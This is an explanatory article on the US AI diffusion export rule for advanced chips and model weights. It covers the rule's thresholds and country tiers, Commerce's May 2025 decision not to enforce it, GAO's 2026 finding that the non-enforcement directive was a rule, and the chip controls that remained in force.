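# The withdrawal of the US AI diffusion rule and the guidance and chip deals that followed

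## What the AI diffusion rule was and how US chip controls work

The AI diffusion rule was a US export regulation of January 2025 that required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It also put the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers that a model learns in training) under export control for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed most of it in November 2026.

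That system rests on the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR are often described as controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. They also cover purely civilian items and some military items that do not warrant the separate regime for arms, according to section 730.3, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website of US trade regulations. BIS has jurisdiction only over items and activities that are "subject to the EAR". These include goods inside the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and certain foreign-made goods covered by the foreign direct product rule, explained below.

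Such an item can move in three ways. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an *export* as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. *§ 734.14*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a *reexport* as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. For example, a manufacturer makes an export when it ships a server from California to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor makes a reexport when it sends the server to a data centre in Malaysia, and the data centre makes an in-country transfer if it later sells the server to another firm in Malaysia. Each step may need a licence, even though no American takes part in the last two.

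Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. BIS classifies items using the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a five-character code. In 3A090, the code for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. An exporter that meets the conditions of a *licence exception* can ship without applying for a licence. Otherwise the exporter applies, and BIS judges the application under a published review policy. The policy may set a presumption of approval, meaning that BIS will normally grant the licence, or a presumption of denial, meaning that it will normally refuse. BIS can therefore tighten or relax a control without changing the list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), for example, moved some chips for China and Macau from a presumption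 of denial to case-by-case review.

### Entry 3A090 and total processing performance

BIS created entry 3A090 in October 2022, in its first controls on AI chips for China, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with the present paragraphs .a and .b. Both paragraphs measure a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

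The result is a sum over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets conventionally count each step as two operations, so anyone who starts from a datasheet can drop it and multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. In an example BIS gives in the entry, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800.

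The figure of 4,800 is also the main threshold, and any chip that reaches it falls under 3A090.a. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Two technical notes specify which value counts, so sellers cannot choose. Under the first, if a chip yields different values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. Under the second, the calculation uses the speed for dense matrices, not the higher speed that manufacturers advertise for sparse ones, where the chip can skip many of the zeros. The H100's sparse figure is twice its dense one.

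If the threshold were based on TPP alone, manufacturers could avoid it by selling smaller chips for buyers to wire together. The entry therefore also uses *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres (counting only those made with modern manufacturing processes). A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls under 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it falls under paragraph .a. With an area of 500 square millimetres, its density would be 4.0 and it would fall under the less restrictive paragraph .b. With an area of 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and neither paragraph would apply.

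The controls are looser for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips. Those with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside both paragraphs, and special licence exceptions are available for those above it. Computers and servers that contain a controlled chip have their own entries, chiefly 4A090, with the same thresholds, so an H100 is still controlled when it is built into a server.

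### Country groups, foreign-made chips and "knowledge"

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and a country can belong to more than one. Group A consists mostly of US allies and partners in export control. Group D contains countries of concern, numbered by type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in D:5. The chip rules usually cover Macau as well, though it is not in that group. Companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country need a licence for advanced chips even for their operations elsewhere, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

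In October 2023 BIS extended the chip licence requirement beyond China to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the favoured groups A:5 and A:6. This brought the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both in D:4, under the controls, but not Poland or Brazil. Before the diffusion rule, a Polish company could generally buy any number of H100s without anyone applying for a licence.

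Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States. The *foreign direct product rule* still makes them subject to the EAR if they meet a product test and a destination test. A chip under 3A090 meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is itself the direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on US-designed tools, so the second criterion covers many chips. The destination test used to cover only chips bound for country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The diffusion rule extended it to any location worldwide (the regulatory text is available as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). BIS has jurisdiction over a chip that meets both tests, but the control list and the country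 groups determine whether a licence is needed.

The destination test applies where there is "knowledge" that the item is going to a place the test covers, and many other provisions of the EAR depend on the same word. According to the law firm Steptoe, its legal meaning includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, or will be, as well as positive knowledge of it. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's disregard of warning signs, and BIS publishes a list of these "red flags". A seller who suspects where the chips are going and deliberately avoids asking may therefore have knowledge under the law.

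### What the diffusion rule provided

The rule extended the licence requirement for chips under 3A090.a to the whole world and divided countries into three groups. Little changed for the United States and 18 partner countries and territories. Companies both located and headquartered in these places could use a new licence exception if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent them out to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The partners were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The existing presumption of denial remained for D:5 countries and Macau.

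All other countries formed a middle group with limits on quantity. Buyers there could receive small amounts under another licence exception. For larger orders, exporters had to apply for a licence, and BIS would presume approval until the country had received 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, after which it would refuse. A country whose government gave the United States security assurances could receive up to twice that amount.

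Companies that wanted more could seek one of two kinds of approval for their data centres as "validated end users". The *universal* authorisation, for companies from the partner countries and the United States, let the holder build data centres almost anywhere outside D:5 and Macau. The holder could place at most 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the partner countries and the United States, and at most 7 per cent in any one of those other countries. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. The *national* authorisation, for companies from the middle group, covered one country at a time and had a ceiling that rose in stages. BIS set the ceilings to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for validated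 end users did not count against the country's limit.

The limits are easier to grasp as numbers of H100s, at 15,824 TPP each:

| Route for the middle group | Limit (million TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| The same, with government assurances | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
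| National authorisation, per company and country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same, in 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

A separate licence exception for the supply chain let private firms outside D:5 and Macau receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train models on them.

For model weights, the rule created entry 4E091. It covered the weights of any closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published them, that had taken 10²⁶ or more operations to train. The technical notes explain that in a simple network with N weights, each item of training data requires 2N operations on the way forward through the network and 4N on the way back, so a data set of D items requires 6ND. A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion items, which for a language model are words or fragments of words. Published weights were exempt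 however large the model, and so were closed models less capable than the best published one. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the partner countries. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could use a licence exception, and could keep weights in a middle-group country if the facility met certain security standards. The rule placed no new restriction on using a model over the internet through applications and programming interfaces.

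### The dates

The rule took legal effect on 13 January 2025, and the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, published it on 15 January. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025. BIS set a later deadline, 15 January 2026, for a few security provisions on data centres, which covered the protection of chips and data, cybersecurity for AI models and the vetting of staff.

On the effective date, the new wording became part of the EAR, including a worldwide licence requirement in entry 3A090, but exporters did not have to follow the main provisions until the compliance date. Before then, BIS let companies that were ready use the new licence exceptions and authorisations, and it counted chips against the country limits from the start of 2025. When the government announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, the text had been law for four months, but almost nobody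 had yet had to comply with it.

Other BIS rules could give the same wording an earlier date. A rule of 16 January 2025 added a note to paragraph 3A090.a, and BIS (2025) explained in February that chips under that note had needed a licence worldwide since 31 January.

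## How the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025

In April 2025, about a month before companies had to comply, seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the diffusion rule. They argued that it burdened US companies and would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Commerce announced the withdrawal in a press release in May but did not change the regulation itself.

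### From the first reports to the compliance date

Lai and Hawkins of Bloomberg broke the news on Wednesday 7 May in *Trump to rescind global chip curbs, prep new AI restrictions*, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans. They said officials would not enforce the rule from 15 May, its compliance date, and were drafting a replacement that would probably centre on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The repeal was not yet final, and officials were still discussing what to do about the controls on model weights. A BIS spokesperson confirmed the general direction, calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler one.

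Axios, citing a source, reported in *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) that the administration would scrap the rule the next day, 8 May. No announcement came that day, but some companies already spoke of the rule as gone. Nvidia welcomed a future "with the AI Diffusion Rule revoked". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, told a Senate committee that week that her company was happy to see the rule rescinded, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*.

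Commerce published its press release on Tuesday 13 May. Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rewrite AI Chip Curbs Reviled by Nvidia and US Allies* (2025) is time-stamped 18:41 UTC, or 2:41 p.m. in Washington. Some accounts give other dates. The lawyer Nikakhtar's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* puts the announcement on 12 May, the date on the PDF version of the release. *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, dates the notice to 7 May. The PDF's file name begins with "05.07", which may explain CGTN's date and suggests that officials had a draft by the day of the first reports.

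The compliance date passed on Thursday 15 May, and BIS had still not amended the regulation. A US company that wanted to send H100s to Poland now legally needed a licence unless one of the new exceptions applied, but BIS's enforcement officials had orders not to act if it shipped without one.

### What the announcement did and what it only promised

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. This *non-enforcement directive* was the only part of the withdrawal with immediate effect. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS promised a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and a replacement rule, but set no date for either. It issued the three guidance documents on Chinese chips, model training and diversion the same day.

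Law firms disagreed about whether the rule had been rescinded. Crowell & Moring said in *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) that BIS had "formally rescinded" it. WilmerHale described it as "paused" in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). Baker McKenzie gave the most exact account in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The firm noted that the export regulations remained unchanged because BIS had published nothing in the Federal Register, but it thought the announcement appeared to restore the pre-January 2025 position for compliance purposes.

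The rule was already in effect, so BIS could remove it from the regulations only by issuing another rule. Several law firms and news reports caused some of the confusion by describing it as due to take effect on 15 May, which made it sound like a plan that the government could simply drop.

Commerce said much the same in January 2026, when it replied to a request for its legal views from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), Commerce explained that it had only announced the start of a rulemaking process and that the diffusion rule would stay in the regulations until that process was complete. By May 2026, a year after the announcement, GAO knew of no steps the department had taken towards completing it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy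 was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The promised regulation took effect on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### The two versions of the press release

Commerce's press release exists in two versions, a PDF dated 12 May and a web page dated 13 May. Both report the non-enforcement directive, but they differ on other points:

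| Subject | PDF dated 12 May | Web page dated 13 May |
|---|---|---|
| The rescission | Commerce "initiated" it | Commerce "announced" it |
| How BIS would formalise it | A Federal Register notice | A regulation |
| Huawei's Ascend chips | Guidance that using them anywhere in the world "violates" US export controls | Guidance "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend chips |

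The change in the first row made little legal difference because neither verb means the rescission was complete. Commerce went back to "initiated" in its reply to GAO. The second change made the promise more precise, since many Federal Register notices do not amend any regulation.

The third mattered most to companies. In the first version, Commerce said that any use of an Ascend chip, even by a Chinese company in China, broke US law. The revised version mentions only risks, which is closer to the guidance, where BIS wrote that such chips had *likely* been made in violation of US controls and that using them *may* break the law.

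BIS changed the text between the afternoon of 13 May, the day of the announcement, and 16 May. The web page shows only its original date, so this range comes from other sources. Bloomberg Law quoted the first wording, "anywhere in the world", in *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025), at 19:17 UTC on 13 May. On 16 May, the law firm Akin added a note to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) that BIS had published an updated press release.

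Two sources from 15 May do not settle when the wording changed. Bloomberg Law's *China Slams US Over 'Bullying' on AI Chips in Sign of Discord* (2025) gives the old wording that morning, but as something Commerce had said earlier in the week. WilmerHale's alert of the same day refers to the "risks" of using Chinese chips, which matches the new wording, but the firm could have taken the word from the guidance document.

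Most of the press noticed the change later. China's Commerce Ministry remarked on the new wording on 19 May, and The Japan Times then reported that the phrase "anywhere in the world" had disappeared. BIS did not explain the change on the page. According to CGTN, China had objected through official channels that the original announcement undermined the trade truce the two countries had reached in Geneva the weekend before. BIS may therefore have softened the text for diplomatic reasons, or it may simply have corrected a summary that went further than the guidance. The PDF with the first wording stayed online, and GAO could still reach it through a link on the revised page in April 2026.

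### The stated reasons and the lobbying

Commerce gave two main reasons in the press release. It said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and imposed burdensome requirements on companies. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries, meaning those in the middle group, "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

The diplomatic complaint applied more strongly to some countries than to others. The decision not to enforce the rule restored largely free trade in these chips for India, Malaysia and Poland. It also removed a cap for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but the 2023 licence requirement still applied to them, so there was still a reason to negotiate.

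Axios reported that both governments had lobbied hard for looser restrictions before the deadline. The Emirates had also pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in US technology and infrastructure over ten years. Nvidia had opposed the rule since the last weeks of the Biden administration. The software and cloud company Oracle was planning an expansion in Malaysia that would have exceeded the rule's limits. The AI developer Anthropic, by contrast, had warned against overly lenient export rules.

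The department announced the withdrawal on 13 May, the day President Trump began his trip to the Middle East. Bloomberg's sources had expected the announcement before he left. The timing suited the Gulf governments, but it is weak evidence that the trip caused the decision. The senators had asked for the withdrawal a month earlier, and the compliance date meant the department had to act that week anyway.

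The chip industry did not get everything it wanted either. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in the same month that US companies should be able to sell to China. The administration had just stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there, which cost the company $5.5 billion in write-downs.

The press release omits Nvidia and the senators' argument that limits on US chips would send buyers to China. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, made a version of it a week later. On 19 May a Malaysian deputy minister said in a speech that the country's new national AI programme would run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The next day Sacks shared reports of the speech as a justification for the repeal, according to Fortune (2025). The deputy minister's office then retracted the remarks about Huawei, which made them weak evidence for Sacks's argument, though the argument may still be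 correct.

### Why an agency might choose non-enforcement

Commerce could have changed the regulation instead. It could have issued a *stay*, which suspends a rule while leaving its text in place. BIS did this in November 2025, when it suspended the amendments made by another export rule for a year (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce could also have moved the compliance date, as BIS did for a different chip rule in April 2026. That rule had a deadline of 13 April, and BIS scheduled a short final rule for publication on 9 April that postponed the deadline by more than eight months (Federal Register, 2026).

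Lack of time does not fully explain why BIS took neither course in May 2025. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) describes how the bureau issued its main chip controls as interim final rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends. The diffusion rule was also an interim final rule. A rule replacing "15 May 2025" with a later date would have been only a few lines long.

Commerce did not explain in the press release why it chose non-enforcement, but the choice had some advantages. A full rescission would have required officials to decide what to do with every part of the rule, including the controls on model weights, while they were still arguing about the replacement. A new compliance date would have given them another deadline for settling that argument. The directive had no end date, and officials could change it without publishing an amendment. It also left the rule available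 to use if negotiations with other governments went badly, although no public document shows that Commerce kept it for that purpose.

Not enforcing the rule could also preserve its new licence exceptions, which companies liked, whereas a complete stay would have suspended them along with the new restrictions. In June 2025 a Semiconductor Industry Association official said the government had told some companies they could still use those exceptions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025).

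The approach also had a procedural advantage. Commerce told GAO that it had merely informed the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. On that view, it did not have to send Congress anything, as it must with a new rule. GAO rejected this argument a year later.

### The risk for exporters

BIS's promise not to enforce the rule did not make it lawful to ignore it. If a US distributor had sent 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in June 2025 without a licence, the shipment would have violated the published rule unless an exception applied. Under the directive, BIS would have taken no action, but the distributor would have been relying on a statement in a press release that BIS had already edited once.

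That protection also had to last for years, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. The distributor in this example would remain exposed until June 2030, well into the next presidential term. Pillsbury thought companies could arguably defend themselves by saying they had relied on the department's public statement, but still advised them to check transactions against the diffusion rule.

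General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations also bans anyone from using, buying, selling, financing or servicing an item if they know an export violation has occurred or will occur in connection with it. If the shipment to Poland was a violation, a bank that lent against the chips or a contractor that maintained them could also be liable if it knew the facts.

Some specialists were unwilling to accept these risks. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a BIS advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise clients "to comply with the rules as they are published". She noted that senior officials were promising more enforcement and higher penalties, and had considered extending the time limit for bringing cases. She doubted that anyone would want to defend a shipment years later by pointing to "something on the website". Most of her clients were smaller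 companies that could not afford a large staff of trade lawyers to judge such questions.

A cautious exporter who followed Laird's advice would apply for licences that BIS no longer required, while competitors shipped without them. A less cautious exporter could wrongly assume that the older controls had lapsed too. Some members of the Semiconductor Industry Association were unsure whether the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 still applied. BIS addressed part of this confusion only in June 2026. According to a legal note on Mondaq, it explained that the directive covered the diffusion rule's newer destination-based requirements but not the older licence requirement for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

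## The rule's legal status while it was not enforced

From May 2025 to November 2026, the diffusion rule was binding law that BIS had promised not to enforce. Officials could call it rescinded because they had decided to withdraw it, but only another published rule could remove its text from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of federal rules in force. The online edition still contained the worldwide licence requirement for chips and the controls on model weights when GAO checked it on 17 April 2026.

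The eighteen-month delay is more likely due to the government not having settled on a replacement. It withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026. Procedure does not explain the delay, because the export control statute exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments before it changes a rule. BIS relied on that exemption in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the stay of another export rule until January 2027.

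### The Congressional Review Act

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO whether the May 2025 press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, Commerce had skipped a step the law requires.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send a report to both houses of Congress and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The report contains a copy of the rule, a short general statement about it and the proposed effective date. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains that Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to overturn the rule by joint resolution. Senators cannot filibuster such a resolution, so a simple majority in each house can pass it. It still needs the president's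 signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A rule that Congress overturns has no force, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a later law allows it.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn one rule before 2017 and 16 in 2017, according to *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026). By GAO's count, members had introduced hundreds of resolutions by 2026, and Congress had overturned 42 rules.

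The Act takes its definition of a rule from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. A rule is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or that describes the agency's organisation, procedure or practice. A letter, a staff manual or a press release can qualify, whatever the agency calls it and wherever it is published.

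### Commerce's argument and GAO's split answer

Commerce argued in its reply of 30 January 2026 that the Act did not apply because the press release was not a final agency action. It relied on *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which the federal appeals court in Washington held that an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and also determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Commerce said the press release met neither condition, because the rescission had only begun and the directive was a matter of enforcement discretion.

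GAO replied in decision B-337935, dated 12 May 2026, that this was the wrong test. Courts use it to decide whether a private party may sue an agency, while the Congressional Review Act concerns Congress's oversight. GAO asked whether the statement was an interim step in a larger process, and it compared two of its 2024 decisions. In one, a federal standards institute had published draft guidance for comment and planned to revise it, and GAO held that the draft was not a rule. In the other, Commerce had published a notice inviting applications for funding and argued that only its later decisions on individual applications would be final. GAO disagreed because the notice had already settled how Commerce would judge applications.

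GAO applied this reasoning to the press release and reached different conclusions about the planned rescission and the directive. The planned rescission resembled the draft guidance because Commerce had announced an intention but had taken none of the steps needed to carry it out, so Congress had nothing to review yet. Enforcement officials already had their orders under the directive, as with the funding notice, and Commerce could not name a procedure in which those orders were a preliminary stage. GAO concluded that the directive was a final decision about enforcement, even though Commerce had yet to make its decision about the regulation's text.

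The directive also met the other parts of the definition. Commerce issued it under its own statutory powers and was not passing on a decision by the president. It applied to every company the diffusion rule regulated, and it concerned future conduct. GAO's decision did not cover the three guidance documents issued the same day, so it remains open whether Commerce should have sent those to Congress too.

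### The three exceptions

The Act exempts three kinds of rule, and GAO found that the directive was none of them. The exemption for rules of "particular applicability" covers decisions about a named party and its circumstances, but the directive covered a whole industry. Another exemption covers agency management and personnel matters, such as staff leave and benefits.

The remaining exemption was harder to dismiss. It covers rules of agency organisation, procedure or practice that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders. GAO accepted that an instruction to enforcement staff was a rule of agency practice, so the case turned on its effect on exporters. Commerce cited two earlier decisions in which GAO had applied this exemption to changes in immigration enforcement, and GAO discussed several others:

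| Agency action | Did the exemption apply? | GAO's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department orders "zero-tolerance" prosecution of illegal entry (2018 decision) | Yes | Immigration law still defined the offence and the penalties |
| Homeland Security stops returning certain migrants to Mexico to await their hearings (2023) | Yes | Their legal right to enter or stay did not change |
| Education Department suspends penalties for missed student loan payments for 12 months (2024) | Yes | Payments were still due and interest still accrued |
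| Credit union regulator ends a duty to report income from overdraft fees (2026) | No | The change encouraged credit unions to alter how they operated |

GAO likened the directive to the credit union case, reasoning that the diffusion rule's requirements were no longer operating in practice and that Commerce was acting as though the rule were already gone. Commerce had told GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", and GAO quoted this as evidence that the directive substantially affected outsiders.

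The comparison with the credit union case is imperfect because the regulator there had withdrawn a duty, while exporters' duties under the diffusion rule were still in the Code of Federal Regulations and GAO itself described the rule as legally in effect. On paper, the exporters were closer to the student borrowers, who still owed their payments. A better way to distinguish the exporters from the borrowers is by how long the relief would last. The Education Department had announced a fixed-length pause, after which penalties would return, whereas Commerce had said it would never apply the rule.

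GAO also counted the rule's new licence exceptions among the provisions that the directive had suspended. In June 2025, however, an industry official reported that the government had told some companies they could keep using the exceptions. Companies that did so were probably acting legally even without that assurance, because the exceptions were part of the published regulation and a press release could not remove them.

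### What GAO could and could not compel

GAO works for Congress and had no power to make Commerce submit the directive, to cancel the directive or to make BIS enforce the diffusion rule. After the decision, GAO confirmed that BIS had not submitted the directive, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS did not indicate whether it would.

The courts also offered little recourse. Hart-Curran notes that the Congressional Review Act bars them from reviewing actions taken under it. Federal appeals courts have applied that bar to an agency's failure to submit a rule. The export control statute separately exempts BIS from the usual judicial review provisions.

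A GAO opinion can let Congress act without the agency's cooperation. When GAO finds that an agency should have submitted a rule, Congress treats the printing of the opinion in the Congressional Record as if the agency had submitted the rule, according to *The Congressional Review Act*, a report by Congress's research service (Brannon and Carey, 2024). Members can then use the special procedures to overturn the rule. On 18 May 2026, six days after GAO's decision, the Senate agreed without objection to Warren's request to print it (Congressional Record, 2026).

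Congress first overturned an agency action by this route in 2018. The action was a bulletin on discrimination in car loans that the consumer finance regulator had issued under President Obama. Republicans controlled both houses, and President Trump signed the repeal of his predecessor's policy. GAO later cited its opinion on that bulletin in the diffusion decision. The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that congressional Republicans had used GAO opinions effectively in this way under both Trump administrations. Democrats had not done the same to Republican policies under Obama or Biden.

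Warren's attempt was more difficult because President Trump would have had to sign a resolution against his own administration's policy. Republicans had been in a similar position in 2012, when GAO found that the Obama administration's offer of waivers from welfare rules was itself a rule. The House voted 250 to 164 to overturn it, but the Senate did not act, according to *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025), from Senator Schiff's office.

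No member of Congress appears to have introduced a resolution against the diffusion press release. Warren did try to use the Act against another BIS decision. The U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 112* (2026), which she introduced with other senators, would have overturned the stay that BIS extended later that year. BIS had published that stay as a rule in the Federal Register, so the senators did not need a GAO opinion first.

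A successful resolution on the diffusion rule would have cancelled the directive and barred Commerce from issuing anything substantially similar. Opponents of the formal repeal could then have argued that the bar covered the repeal too. If that argument had succeeded, the diffusion rule would have stayed in place until Congress passed another law.

### What the decision meant for companies

Under the Congressional Review Act, a rule cannot take effect until the agency submits it to Congress. If GAO was right, the directive had never been legally valid. This mattered more to exporters, who had been treating the press release as permission, than to BIS, which can decline to open a case without issuing a rule. Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule remained in effect "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance".

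The government has five years from each violation to bring a case, so it could bring one until November 2031 over a shipment made on 18 November 2026, the day before the formal rescission. The next president takes office in January 2029 and will have about 16 months to act on the earliest shipments, those of May 2025, and almost three years to act on the latest.

Rescinding the rule does not by itself end these cases. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute someone for breaking a regulation it had since revoked, if the regulation was in force when the violation occurred.

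The strength of a defence based on Commerce's public word depends partly on the date. In 2025 an exporter could point to a government web page with "rescission" in its title. After 12 May 2026 anyone could read in GAO's decision that Commerce still regarded the rule as part of the Code, so a claim to have believed the rule was already rescinded became less convincing. The exporter could still say that it had trusted the promise not to enforce the rule, and could cite the preamble to the rescission, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". A later administration that wanted to punish such a shipment would have to account for both statements, so a prosecution for an ordinary sale to a friendly country seems unlikely.

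The risk was greater where the promise's scope was unclear. Some parts of the diffusion rule only codified earlier BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" over whether those parts were still valid. For example, an exporter that assumed the press release covered a sale to a Chinese-owned buyer outside China could have broken a restriction that BIS was still enforcing.

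## Chip restrictions that stayed in force

The non-enforcement directive covered only the diffusion rule. BIS had restricted AI chips since October 2022, and its older rules still required licences for sales to China, to most of the Middle East and to Chinese-owned companies in any country. Other rules covered fast memory, chip factories and individual companies.

| Control | In force from | What needs a licence | How BIS reviews applications |
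|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, for China | Presumption of denial for most buyers |
| Country expansion | 17 November 2023 | The same items for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 | Presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau, of approval for most others |
| Headquarters rule | 17 November 2023 | The same items for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate | Presumption of denial |
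| Memory controls | December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory for D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial for most buyers |
| Foundry due diligence rule | 31 January 2025 | Chips from modern factories, unless the maker can show they are not advanced AI chips | Depends on the destination and buyer |
| Entity List | Huawei added in May 2019 | Usually everything subject to the EAR, for a listed company | Usually presumption of denial |

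### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The first controls applied only to China, and only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the processing power of its two best chips, cut their connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed requirement, which brought both chips under the controls.

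Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just below the new limits. It has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. Paragraph .b of entry 3A090 starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2, so the H20 fell just short of both thresholds. But its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a great deal for running a model after training, and neither paragraph .a nor .b sets a threshold for it.

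In 2023 the US extended the controls to more countries to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through third countries. The controls then covered 45 countries, including most of the Middle East. BIS said it would apply a presumption of approval to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but the licence requirement still let officials refuse an order or attach conditions to it.

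### Memory, chip factories and listed companies

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. BIS added it to the control list in December 2024 as paragraph 3A090.c. The control covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every stack then in production. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The control therefore limits how many AI chips a Chinese company can finish, even if it can make the processors at home. The diffusion rule did not change this control, so the rule's withdrawal did not affect it.

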